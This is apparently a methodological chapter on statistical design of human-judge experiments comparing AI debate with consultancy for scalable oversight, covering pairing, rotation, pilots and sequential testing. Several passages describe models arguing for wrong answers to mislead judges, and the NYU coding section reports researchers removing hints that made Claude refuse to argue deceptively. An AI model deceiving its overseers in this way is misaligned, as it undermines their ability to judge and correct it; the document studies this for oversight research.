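Even with this much data, the conclusion depended on the analysis. For practical reasons, the team recruited in two waves and changed the instructions and bonuses in between. In the first wave, people with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and if the team had stopped there, it could have reported that the list was harmful. In the second wave, people with the list did slightly better (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). The two effects differ by about three percentage points, with a standard error of about two, so chance could explain the difference.

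The choice of statistical model also affected the result. The researchers measured how much each person's probability for the correct answer rose during a session. When they compared one average per person, the group with the list did not improve significantly less than the other group (p = 0.09). When they modeled the individual answers, the same comparison gave p = 0.010. That model allowed people to differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved, so it treated 48 related improvements by one person as nearly independent evidence. The team had registered the comparison of averages as its primary test before collecting data, so there is little doubt that its result is the one to emphasize.

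The narrow interval applies only to the 48 questions in the experiment. If the effect of the list had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error for similar questions in general would be about three points, and a gain of nearly 5 points would remain possible. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple protocols they tested, which did not include debates with several rounds. Their second experiment is strong evidence against this particular list of checks, but a team would still have to test whether a full debate improves on open consultancy.

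## Comparing protocols on the same questions and the same judges

Michael and colleagues collected 250 judgments, and their ten-point difference was only just significant. Part of the uncertainty in such a comparison comes from luck, because one protocol may get easier questions or better judges. A team can remove much of this luck by testing the protocols on the same questions and with the same judges, which statisticians call pairing. Pairing costs little because the team buys the same number of judgments and only changes who judges what.

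### What pairing saves

Suppose people judge each of n questions once under debate and once under consultancy. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and let r be the correlation between the two scores on the same question. The variance of the difference in average accuracy is

**variance = 2σ²(1 − r) ÷ n**

If r is zero, the variance is the same as for two independent samples. If r is 0.5, it halves, and so does the number of judgments needed for a given precision.

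With right-or-wrong verdicts, it is easier to work with the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ in correctness. Suppose judges are 84% accurate under debate and 74% under consultancy, and their verdicts differ in correctness on 20% of questions. The pairs must then divide like this:

| | Right under consultancy | Wrong under consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under debate** | 69% | 15% |
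| **Wrong under debate** | 5% | 11% |

On 80% of the questions, both verdicts are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't favor either protocol. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the other 20% and checks whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. If d is the share of pairs that differ and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

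**n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²**

Each pair scores +1 if only the debate verdict is right, −1 if only the consultancy verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is d if the protocols are equally accurate and d − δ² if their accuracies differ by δ, so the formula has two square roots. With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.10, it gives 155 pairs, or 310 judgments, compared with 514 in the earlier calculation for independent samples. The next table keeps the same two accuracies and varies how often the verdicts differ.

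| Pairs that differ in correctness | Correlation | Pairs needed | Judgments needed | Saving compared with 514 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.58 | 116 | 232 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.43 | 155 | 310 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.27 | 194 | 388 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.11 | 234 | 468 | 9% |
| 33.7% | 0 | 262 | 524 | none |

In the last row, the verdicts are unrelated, so they differ on 33.7% of questions by chance alone (0.84 × 0.26 + 0.16 × 0.74) and there is no saving. The total is slightly above 514 only because the two formulas use different approximations.

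### Pairing by question and pairing by judge

Pairing by question means that the same questions appear under both protocols, usually before different judges. The two verdicts on a question are then correlated only because some questions are harder than others. A correlation of 0.43 would require accuracy to vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The errors in Khan and colleagues' debates seem to have been spread much more evenly across questions, so a team should not count on a 40% saving from shared questions alone.

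Jain and colleagues provide a real example, although they compared people with an AI system rather than two protocols. On the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence, it was 60.5% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people. In a regression that accounted for the shared sentences, the difference was 2.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.006). Treating the human and AI verdicts as independent would have given about 2.7. Pairing therefore reduced the number of sentences needed by only around 6%, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on different sentences. Two groups of people would probably share more mistakes.

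Pairing by judge means that each person works under both protocols, on different questions. The correlation ρ between two judgments by the same person is small, so pairing one debate with one consultancy saves little. The saving becomes large when each judge makes many judgments. If each judge makes m judgments under only one protocol, the variance of the estimated difference between protocols is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing those m judgments equally between the protocols cancels lasting differences in skill and lowers the factor to 1 − ρ.

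With 18 judgments per judge and a ρ of 0.05, the factor falls from 1.85 to 0.95, so the team needs about half as many judgments. In the earlier example of a $10,000 budget with 48 judges and 864 judgments, the minimum detectable difference falls from 10.6 points to 7.6.

The same thing happens with questions when several people judge each one. Khan and colleagues collected about 20 judgments per question. If they had assigned half the questions to debate and half to consultancy, a correlation of 0.05 between judgments of the same question would have nearly doubled the variance. Using every question under every protocol avoided this.

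These savings depend on debate helping about equally across all judges and questions. If its effect varies, the team still needs enough judges and questions to average out the differences.

### Rotating judges and questions

Giving the same judge the same question under both protocols would be the most direct pairing, but the judge would bring knowledge from the first session into the second. A judge who has followed a debate about Pashkov and the guns, for example, already knows the key passages and remembers the verdict when a consultant brings up the same question. Waiting a few weeks may weaken the memory but won't reliably erase it.

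Researchers avoid the problem by pairing across a group. They split the questions into two sets, A and B, and randomly assign judges to four groups:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A under debate | Set B under consultancy |
| 2 | Set A under consultancy | Set B under debate |
| 3 | Set B under debate | Set A under consultancy |
| 4 | Set B under consultancy | Set A under debate |

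Every judge works under both protocols, every question appears under both, and no judge sees a question twice. Each protocol comes first in half of the groups. Studies with more protocols need more sets and groups, as in the four-way rotation that Khan and colleagues used.

An example with groups 1 and 2 shows how the rotation cancels the effects of practice and question difficulty. Suppose judges score 76% on set A under consultancy in the first half. Debate adds 10 points, practice adds 4 points in the second half, and set B is 6 points harder. Group 1 scores 86% under debate and 74% under consultancy, a difference of 12 points. Group 2 scores 84% and 76%, a difference of 8 points. The average difference is 10 points, which is the true effect of debate. If everyone had done consultancy first and debate second on equally hard questions, the study would have reported 14 points.

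### Practice, trust and dropout

The effect of practice cancels out only if practice helps equally under both protocols. It did not in the study by Jain and colleagues. As participants gained experience, AI-selected evidence stopped helping them, and displays that included the AI's verdict and confidence became harmful. If debate mainly helps beginners, a rotated study gives an average over beginners and experienced judges, which depends on how long the study lasts. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between protocols separately for early and late sessions.

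Fatigue has the opposite effect, and rotation cancels it under the same condition. A protocol with long transcripts may tire judges more than one with short transcripts, and tired judges then score lower on whatever comes next. Short sessions on separate days reduce fatigue at little cost, unless judges forget to come back.

Changes in judges' trust are harder to deal with. A judge who has watched two debaters argue opposite sides, both with genuine quotations, has learned that a convincing argument can be wrong, and may then be more suspicious of a consultant. If this raises accuracy in later consultancies by 6 points, while experience of consultancy has no effect on later debates, debate's measured advantage falls from 10 points to 4 in the groups that start with debate. It stays at 10 in the other groups, so the study reports an average of 7. Statisticians call this a carry-over effect,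 and rotation cancels it only when it is equally strong in both directions.

The team can check for carry-over by analyzing only the first half of each judge's work, before anyone has switched protocols. This check is weak because it uses only half of the judgments and gives up pairing by judge. In the $10,000 example, the minimum detectable difference would rise from 7.6 points to 13. It is better to limit carry-over from the start by letting everyone practice both protocols before the scored sessions, telling judges how often consultants defend the wrong answer, and not revealing which verdicts were right.

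If carry-over seems likely to be strong, using separate judges for each protocol is safer despite the cost. When Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of assistance, they divided their participants so that nobody worked with more than one. They launched the studies at the same time so that differences between dates would not affect the comparison.

Dropout can also unbalance a rotation. Suppose a quarter of the people who start with consultancy leave at the halfway point and are 12 points less accurate than those who stay. The judges who go on to debate are then 3 points more accurate than the original group. If nobody leaves the groups that start with debate, debate's average will be about 1.3 points too high. Quality filters can have the same effect if they remove more sessions under one protocol than another. The team should set the rules for removing sessions in advance, apply them without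 looking at the verdicts, and report how many sessions each protocol lost.

### An analysis that matches the design

A rotated study needs an analysis that takes account of who judged what. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct verdict, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

**log-odds of a correct verdict = a + b × debate + g × position + judge + question**

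Here "debate" is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy, and "position" is the session's place in the judge's sequence. The model also estimates an adjustment for each judge's skill and each question's difficulty, so the coefficient b is the effect of debate for a given judge, question and position. These adjustments reduce the bias from dropout, since the model largely compares each remaining judge's debates with the same judge's consultancies. They cannot correct the bias from judges who leave because one protocol confuses them.

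The model should also allow b to differ between judges and between questions. Leaving this out can make a result look too certain, as in Recchia and colleagues' analysis of individual answers.

Small studies often have too little data to estimate all these terms. A simple check is to subtract each judge's accuracy under consultancy from their accuracy under debate and run a t-test on the differences. With 21 judges, the test has 21 data points, however many judgments each person gave. The team can then repeat the calculation with one difference per question. If the result is significant across judges but not across questions, it may depend on the particular questions.

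### When consultancy always comes first

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows what can happen without rotation. The COVID-19 part began with 68 judges, half of them skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges decided whether claims were true, for example that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. The AI advisors could cite web pages, including misinformation when defending a false answer, but judges could not read the sources.

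All 68 judges did consultancy first, which produced 448 usable sessions. The researchers then chose 51 of the judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 judges produced another 448 sessions.

Judges were 70.1% accurate after debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for skeptics. The average is about ten points, which puts accuracy in consultancy at about 60%. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the average advantage would run from about 4 to 16 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

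Order and selection are more serious possibilities. Judges had done an average of at least 6.6 consultancies before they saw a debate, so they had practiced questioning an AI advisor, and some had probably learned to distrust one. Jain and colleagues' recruits became about 8 points more accurate between an early wave and a later one, although they had practiced on many more items. Selection could add to this. If the 17 judges who did not go on to debates were 12 points less accurate than the other 51, their absence would account for 3 of the 10 points.

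The researchers' regression adjusts for each judge, which should reduce the effect of selection, but it doesn't adjust for individual claims. It also can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of protocol, because every debate came after every consultancy, so a term for order would be identical to the term for debate. The researchers list their sample of people and the type of claim as limitations, but not the order of the sessions.

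The selected judges do not seem to have known more about COVID-19 when the debates began. Before the sessions, judges' answers had a Brier score of 0.266 in consultancy and 0.272 in debate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The selected judges may still have been better at evaluating arguments, which would affect only their later answers.

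After the sessions, the score worsened to 0.335 in consultancy and improved to 0.231 in debate. Practice would need a large effect to turn harm into benefit after six or seven sessions. Language model judges, which could not learn between sessions, were also more accurate with debate. Khan and colleagues, who did rotate their protocols, also found a ten-point advantage for debate. Debate probably helped judges in the COVID-19 study, but its true advantage could easily be several points smaller than ten.

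The difference between mainstream and skeptical judges is much less certain. Mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times those of skeptics in consultancy (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 times those of skeptics in debate (0.71 to 1.71). Comparing these two figures directly is risky because one comes from a model that controls for political stance and the other from a model that controls for type of residence.

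A combined model tests the difference properly and gives an interaction odds ratio of 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), where 1 would mean that debate helped both groups equally. The result is compatible with a much larger benefit for mainstream judges, but also with no difference. Practice is less of a concern here, because its effect cancels if it helped both groups equally. The weakness is sample size, since the gap between the two groups' advantages has a standard error of about 6.3 points, twice that of the average advantage. Detecting a ten-point gap with 80% power would have taken about 2,800 sessions instead of 896.

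The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also has judges assess claims about climate change. Its abstract reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate across the two topics and doesn't mention rotation or a change in how judges were chosen. A benefit on a second topic makes chance an even less likely explanation, but it would not rule out a practice effect if judges again did consultancy first.

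The researchers could use their existing data to compare the 51 selected judges' debates with the same judges' consultancies, which would remove most of the selection effect. This might slightly understate the benefit of debate, since some judges may have been selected after an unusually good run of consultancies. The researchers could also check whether accuracy rose during the consultancy phase. With 224 sessions in each half of that phase, the uncertainty would be about 9 points either way, so they could detect only a large practice effect.

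Rotation would have separated these effects at about the same cost. The 68 judges averaged about 13 sessions each, 896 in total, and the researchers had prepared up to 15 claims per person. Each judge could have done six or seven sessions under each protocol, with half the judges starting with debate. Both kinds of session took about 11 minutes, so the pay would have been the same, and the team had already spent $1,973 on screening. Rotation would have required both interfaces to be ready at the start.

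The researchers could still have selected the most thoughtful judges if they had done so before the scored sessions. One practice session under each protocol for all 68 people would have added 136 sessions. At the earlier estimate of $3.91 each, that is about $530, or a tenth of the estimated cost of the study. The practice would also have given everyone some experience of both protocols before the comparison began.

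## Pilot studies and what they can and cannot settle

A well-designed experiment can still fail if sessions take twice as long as planned or judges misunderstand the instructions. Teams look for such problems in a pilot, a small trial run before the main study. *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) describes a pilot as a check on whether recruitment, randomization, retention and measurement will work, not as a test of the hypothesis. In oversight experiments, too, a team can use a few dozen pilot sessions to measure costs and find faults, but those sessions provide little evidence about which protocol is better.

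### What thirty sessions can measure

Suppose a team runs a pilot of 15 debates and 15 consultancies at the pay rate and fee assumed for the COVID-19 study. If the sessions average 11 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6, all 30 cost about $117. The 95% interval for the average length runs from about 9 to 13 minutes, which puts the cost per session between $3.15 and $4.70. That range is narrow enough for a budget. But if the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between the protocols extends 29 points either side of the estimate.

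Pilots are also good at finding common faults. A fault that affects one session in ten has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 sessions, and one that affects one in five has the same chance in only 14. Khan and colleagues found such a fault while training their judges. They showed each judge a score designed to reward honest statements of confidence, but many judges thought the best strategy was always to be as confident as possible. The team removed the score and had everyone complete a calibration game, which took one to two hours. At $35 an hour, the actual pay rate reported in the paper, the game cost between $735 and $1,470 for 21 judges. Without the game, the confidence ratings in the main test could have been useless.

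Asking judges for feedback is cheaper still. Partway through their preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues sent a form to their 21 judges, and 16 replied. Of those 16, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, 81% relied mostly on the quotations, and 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. The next experiment tested argument length.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of dropout. If five of 20 recruits drop out, the confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 49%. A small pilot also can't measure how much judges differ in skill. If five judges each give eight verdicts at 80% accuracy, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which would hide the nine-point standard deviation in true skill that a ρ of 0.05 implies.

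The team should also look at accuracy under each protocol separately. If judges are near 50%, the help they get may be useless or the questions too hard. If they are near 100%, a better protocol cannot raise accuracy much. In consultancy, a score near 100% can also mean the consultants defending wrong answers rarely persuade the judges.

### The NYU coding debates

A group at New York University ran into this problem when it tried to test debate with a larger expertise gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how judges with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. In one question, the function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", the input was "Hello world", and the possible outputs were 0 and 1.

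Language models argued for the outputs in either debate or consultancy. Judges could question them and use a search engine to check claims about the programming language. The researchers wanted to study models that could exploit a judge's ignorance, so they included consultancy partly to check that dishonest consultants succeeded fairly often.

Five judges hired through Pareto took part in two pilots. All of them had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments and needed little training. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, which gave 10 judgments per protocol.

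| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems | APPS, "interview" level, much harder |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average turns, debate and consultancy | 5.5 and 7.4 | 7.6 and 8.1 |

In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued in vague terms and did not discuss the code in detail, even when the researchers changed its instructions. The consultant defending 1 as the output for "Hello world" said the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. A debater in another session called its own answer implausible. One judge worked through a function step by step and solved it, so the expertise gap was smaller than intended. Both errors in debate were on the same question.

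The researchers switched to harder questions because judges had done so well in consultancy. They also changed the model and gave it an execution trace, a record of what the program does at each step. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the trace to support the wrong answer. They hoped the traces would make arguments more concrete, but the models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 was less than 5.

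Claude also refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team had to remove those hints. On the easy questions it often refused anyway or switched to the correct answer. This happened less on the harder questions, but the honest debaters made more mistakes on them. Judges hardly used the search engine, and some typed in only the name of a variable. The team stopped because it could not find questions on which the models would argue well for wrong answers and still be reliable when defending right ones.

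The scores alone would not have justified this decision. With ten correct answers out of ten, the 95% interval for true accuracy extends down to 69%. In Khan and colleagues' main test, dishonest consultants did mislead judges, and accuracy under consultancy was 78%. A protocol with that accuracy would produce a perfect score in ten sessions about 8% of the time.

Only the few sessions with dishonest consultants bear directly on the question. In the first pilot, judges' average confidence in the correct answer was 84% with honest consultants, 80% with dishonest ones and 82% overall, so there must have been five of each. The same calculation for the second pilot (65.6%, 87.5% and 70%) gives eight honest consultants and two dishonest ones. None of the seven dishonest consultants misled a judge, and the one wrong verdict followed a session with an honest consultant. With only seven dishonest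 consultants, the true rate of deception could still be as high as 41%.

The decision was reasonable because the transcripts showed why the judges were right. The models contradicted themselves, conceded, or gave absurd reasons, and collecting more judgments would not have fixed that. Khan and colleagues had seen the same behavior on exam-style questions, where models defending wrong answers often gave up and changes to the instructions did not stop them. They therefore warn against using judges' accuracy to choose between debaters, since a dishonest debater that always concedes would produce 100% accuracy.

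Stopping also saved money. If each session took half an hour at $35 an hour, the 40 judgments cost $700 in wages, while the 514 needed to detect a ten-point difference would have cost about $9,000. The postmortem rightly does not count the pilots as evidence against debate. Over both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, but a consultant that can't mislead anyone makes consultancy look better than it would with a more capable liar.

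The team could have learned more from the same number of sessions by making every consultant dishonest without telling the judges. Each judge had only two consultancies per pilot, so few would have noticed. If all 20 attempts at deception had failed, the upper limit on the rate of deception would have fallen from 41% to 17%.

The researchers did not try fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of the desired behavior) or using one that had never learned to refuse. Julian Michael, who worked on the project, later co-wrote *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which did train debaters to persuade but went back to reading comprehension and used model judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* returns to code with newer models and reports that debate helped several weaker model judges. It used a non-adversarial setup and no human judges,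 so it does not show whether non-programmers can resist a model that argues well for a wrong answer.

### Seven rounds before the main test

Khan and colleagues ran seven preliminary experiments with human judges between November 9 and December 20, 2023, before starting their main test. These experiments produced 2,362 of the 3,315 judgments (71%), and the main test produced the other 953.

| Round | Questions | Judgments | What the team changed or tested |
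|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 567 | First trial of static and interactive protocols, with GPT-4 and one draft per argument |
| 2 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4 Turbo, with another model choosing the best of four drafts |
| 3 | 16 | 170 | New instructions that encouraged debaters to challenge each other |
| 4 | 16 | 336 | Debates only; a model criticized each argument and the debater revised it |
| 5 | 32 | 578 | Short arguments (80–110 words) against long ones (300–350); new instructions and a new model to choose drafts |
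| 6 | 16 | 318 | Consultants got twice as many words per turn as debaters, to equalize the length of transcripts |
| 7 | 16 | 241 | Interactive protocols with stronger debaters and consultants |

At the earlier estimate of $5.40 per judgment, the seven rounds cost about $12,800 in wages and the main test about $5,100. A team that had to write the 144 questions itself, at $97 each, would spend about another $14,000, more than the judges' wages. Khan and colleagues avoided using up some hard questions by training judges on easy ones about magazine articles. Other teams can do the same when they only need to test the software or the instructions.

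The sixth round was probably the most useful for the final conclusion. A debate has two speakers, so with equal limits per turn its transcript is longer than a consultancy's, and judges might do better simply because they have more to read. Judges still did better with debate when the team controlled for length. If the team had noticed this difference in length only after the main test, they would have had to run the test again.

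Most of the rounds were too small to show whether a change had improved the debaters. If half of the judgments in rounds 2 and 3 were debates and accuracy in round 2 was 88%, the new instructions in round 3 would have had to raise accuracy to about 99% for the comparison to have 80% power. Accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across all the experiments, about as much variation as chance would produce in rounds of this size. Each round also used new questions, and several changed more than one thing at once.

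The team chose its debaters mostly with model judges, on hundreds of questions, so it did not depend on these comparisons. It used people to check that promising versions also worked for them. For a check like this, 20 or 30 sessions and a careful reading of the transcripts would often be enough.

Khan and colleagues also report results for all 3,315 judgments combined, which are similar to those of the main test. Pooling most reduces the uncertainty from sampling questions, because it raises their number from 47 to 191. Under the earlier assumption that debate's effect varies by 20 points across questions and 10 across judges, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.4 points to about 2.9. It can't fall much further without new judges, because the same 21 people took part throughout.

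The pooled figure averages over different models, instructions and word limits, and includes early rounds that did not control transcript length, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage for any one version of debate. Debate beat consultancy in all six preliminary rounds that compared them, which is better evidence that the advantage does not depend on one particular setup. If the two protocols were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The main test is still the best estimate of the size of the advantage, because the team ran it on new questions after finalizing the design.

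### Why a pilot's difference should not set the sample size

The difference observed in a pilot is usually too imprecise to use in the sample-size formula. Suppose the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, so the main study needs 257 judgments per protocol. A pilot with 50 judgments per protocol would estimate the difference with a standard error of 8.1 points. About one such pilot in nine would show an advantage of 20 points or more, and another one in nine would show no advantage.

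The table gives the sample size a team would choose after different pilot results, and the power that sample size would actually provide. For simplicity, the variance is the same in every row.

| Difference in the pilot | Judgments planned per protocol | Power to detect the true 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,026 | over 99% |
| 10 points | 257 | 80% |
| 15 points | 114 | 46% |
| 20 points | 64 | 29% |

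These errors do not balance out, because teams rarely act on the first row. If this team can afford at most 300 judgments per protocol, it will go ahead only when the pilot shows a difference of at least 9.25 points. That happens 54% of the time, and the average difference in those pilots is 16 points. The main studies that follow have an average power of about 48%, so the team's chance of getting a significant result is 26% (0.54 × 0.48). If it had ignored the pilot's difference and bought all 300 judgments per protocol, the chance would have been 86%.

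Kraemer and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warn that clinical researchers who use pilots this way are likely to abandon studies worth doing and to make the remaining ones too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call the second problem follow-up bias. Their simulations show that it leaves main studies underpowered even when researchers publish every result. The selection happens before publication, when a team decides which pilots to follow up.

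The NYU pilots show how misleading the calculation can be. Consultancy was 15 points ahead of debate across the two pilots, and by the formula, 72 judgments per protocol would have been enough to confirm this. A study of that size might well have found a significant difference, but that difference would have reflected how badly the models lied.

One partial remedy is to plan for a smaller difference than the pilot found. In the textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens describes "safeguard power", which uses the lower end of a 60% confidence interval. After a pilot that showed 20 points, the team in the example would plan for 13.2 points and buy 147 judgments per protocol instead of 64. Its power to detect the true 10 points would rise from 29% to 56%, which is still too low. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, note more generally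 that power calculated from a pilot is itself an estimate, whose uncertainty researchers usually ignore.

### What to plan from instead

The sample size should depend on the smallest difference that would matter. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* distinguishes the effect a trial may find from the effect worth finding, and a pilot can give only a hint about the first. The team has to decide what gain in accuracy would justify a more expensive or complicated protocol. If that gain is five points, it needs about 943 judgments per protocol at the accuracies used earlier, whatever the pilot showed. Pairing can reduce that number, and planned interim analyses would let the team stop early if the difference is large.

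The pilot can still supply other numbers for the calculation. *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, a review of medical trials, describes using a pilot to estimate only the variability of the results or the rate in the control group. When verdicts are either right or wrong, accuracy under the existing protocol gives both. If 50 pilot consultancies are 74% accurate, the confidence interval is about 62% to 86%. Detecting a ten-point gain would take 343 judgments per protocol at the lower end and 125 at the upper end. A cautious team would budget for 343. At $6 per judgment, that would cost about $1,000 more across both protocols than budgeting for the 257 needed at 74%.

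The right size for a pilot depends on what the team needs to learn from it, so rules of thumb from other fields can mislead. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that one common rule, 12 participants per group, is based on how precisely a pilot can estimate variance, not on its power to detect an effect. Twelve judges might be enough to time the sessions but too few to estimate dropout.

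Small pilots work best when the possible answers are far apart and the team decides in advance what it will do about each one. Suppose a team runs 20 consultancies with dishonest consultants and will stop the project if fewer than two consultants mislead the judge. If the true rate of deception is one in three, the team would wrongly stop about 0.3% of the time. If the rate is only 5%, it would stop 74% of the time. The pilot would cost $350 in wages for half-hour sessions at $35 an hour.

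## Deciding during the study where the next judgments go

Once the main study starts, the team can use the early judgments to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. It can stop early, give more sessions to one condition, or ask more people about a particular question. Oversight researchers do not seem to have tried any of this with human judges. Khan and colleagues, for example, gave every judge a fixed batch of questions. The evidence on these methods therefore comes from medicine, machine translation and simulations, and the savings for debate and consultancy given here are calculations.

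### Testing more than once

Suppose a team plans 514 judgments, tests the difference between two protocols after 257, and stops if p is below 0.05. Otherwise it collects the rest and tests again. If the protocols are equally good, the team has two chances to get a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that two tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 8%, five to 14%, and ten to 19%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives the 19% figure for five interim analyses, which looks like a mistake.

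The remedy is to require a smaller p-value at every look at the data. Pocock illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After 126 patients, 31 of 59 had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the researchers had planned five looks, they would have needed p below 0.0158 at each, so this result would have been inconclusive.

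### One look at half the sample

A study that follows such a plan has a group-sequential design. With one look halfway and one at the end, Pocock's method requires p below 0.029 both times. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a very strict threshold at the first look and one close to the usual threshold at the end. The table shows both methods for the earlier example, in which judges are 84% accurate under debate and 74% under the other protocol. Each design has 80% power.

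| | Single test | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value needed halfway | none | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| p-value needed at the end | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Maximum number of judgments | 514 | 518 | 571 |
| Chance of stopping halfway if the difference is real | none | 21% | 46% |
| Average judgments if the difference is real | 514 | 464 | 438 |
| Average judgments if there is no difference | 514 | 517 | 562 |

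The average saving is about 10% with O'Brien–Fleming and 15% with Pocock. At $40 a judgment, that is $2,000 or $3,000 out of about $20,600. Savings grow with power, because a larger study is more likely to have a clear answer halfway. For 90% power, figures in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* work out to savings of 12% for a slightly stricter version of O'Brien–Fleming and 22% for Pocock.

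O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice for a small team because it adds only four judgments to the maximum. Pocock's method saves more on average, but the team must be able to pay for 57 extra judgments if the study runs to the end, as it usually will when the protocols are equally good.

A strict threshold at the first look also makes a study less likely to stop on an early result that later data don't support. The first wave of Recchia and colleagues' checklist experiment showed an apparent harm (p = 0.027) that did not recur in the second. If the first wave had been a planned look at half the sample, Pocock's rule would have stopped the study there, while O'Brien–Fleming would have let it continue.

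Studies that stop early also overestimate the difference, since they stop when chance has made it look large. If the true difference is 10 points, studies that stop halfway report 14 points on average with Pocock and 17 with O'Brien–Fleming, compared with 11 for significant results from the single-test design. *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting an adjusted estimate alongside the raw one. The raw estimate is still useful for a later meta-analysis, where studies that stopped early get less weight because they are smaller, and studies that continued offset their overestimates.

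### Making an early look work in practice

The saving depends on how quickly the team can stop, because it still pays for sessions that run while someone checks and analyzes the data. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) assumes, in a clinical example, that 75 more patients enroll before the interim result is ready. In the debate example, Pocock's saving falls from 15% to 9% if 60 more judgments arrive during the analysis. A team can avoid this by pausing the sessions for a day or two.

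The thresholds in the table also assume that the two halves of the data are independent. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, lists this assumption among the limits of sequential testing. If the same judges supply both halves, a few unusually good ones can distort both results in the same direction. It is safer to let half the judges finish all their sessions before the look and to recruit the rest only if the study continues. The team then avoids screening and training people it does not need. Using new questions in the second half also helps keep the halves independent.

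The interim look doesn't have to come at exactly 50%. *Sequential Analysis* explains how to recalculate the thresholds if it comes late, as long as the results didn't influence the timing. The team should write the rule down before collecting data and keep the interim result from anyone who takes part in sessions. Pocock warned that interim results can change how investigators behave, and a debater who knows that debate is losing might well argue differently.

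### Stopping when success is unlikely

A team can also stop because a useful result has become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. A simple rule is to stop if debate is not ahead at the halfway look. When the protocols are equally good, adding this rule to the O'Brien–Fleming design ends the study early half the time. The average study then uses about 388 judgments, a quarter fewer than the single-test design, which saves about $5,000 at $40 per judgment. If debate is 10 points better, the rule wrongly stops the study only 2% of the time. Most of those studies would not have found a significant difference anyway, so power falls by about 0.3 percentage points.

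More aggressive futility rules reduce power more. In a hypothetical trial in *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024), two futility looks reduce power by about 2%. Teams sometimes base the decision to stop on conditional power, the chance that the finished study will be significant given the results so far. Conditional power depends heavily on what they assume about the remaining data. Suppose debate is 3 points ahead halfway through the study. Conditional power is then 42% if the true difference is the planned 10 points, but only 5% if it is 3 points.

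*Sequential Analysis* recommends a non-binding futility rule, meaning that the team calculates its significance thresholds as if it might ignore the rule. If the team has a good reason to continue after the futility rule is met, it can then do so without raising the false-positive rate.

A team that stops for futility still can't conclude that debate doesn't help, because after 259 judgments the 95% interval for the difference extends about 10 points either way.

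### Which condition gets the next judgment

Some conditions need more judgments than others because their results vary more. One more judgment in a condition that already has n lowers the variance of that condition's average by about σ² ÷ n², where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. If the judgment costs c, the team gets the most precision for its money when σ² ÷ (n²c) is the same in every condition. The number of judgments in each should therefore follow

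**n ∝ σ ÷ √c**

The rule applies when all conditions count equally in the final result. When σ is the same in every condition, it reduces to the earlier advice to buy fewer judgments of an expensive protocol.

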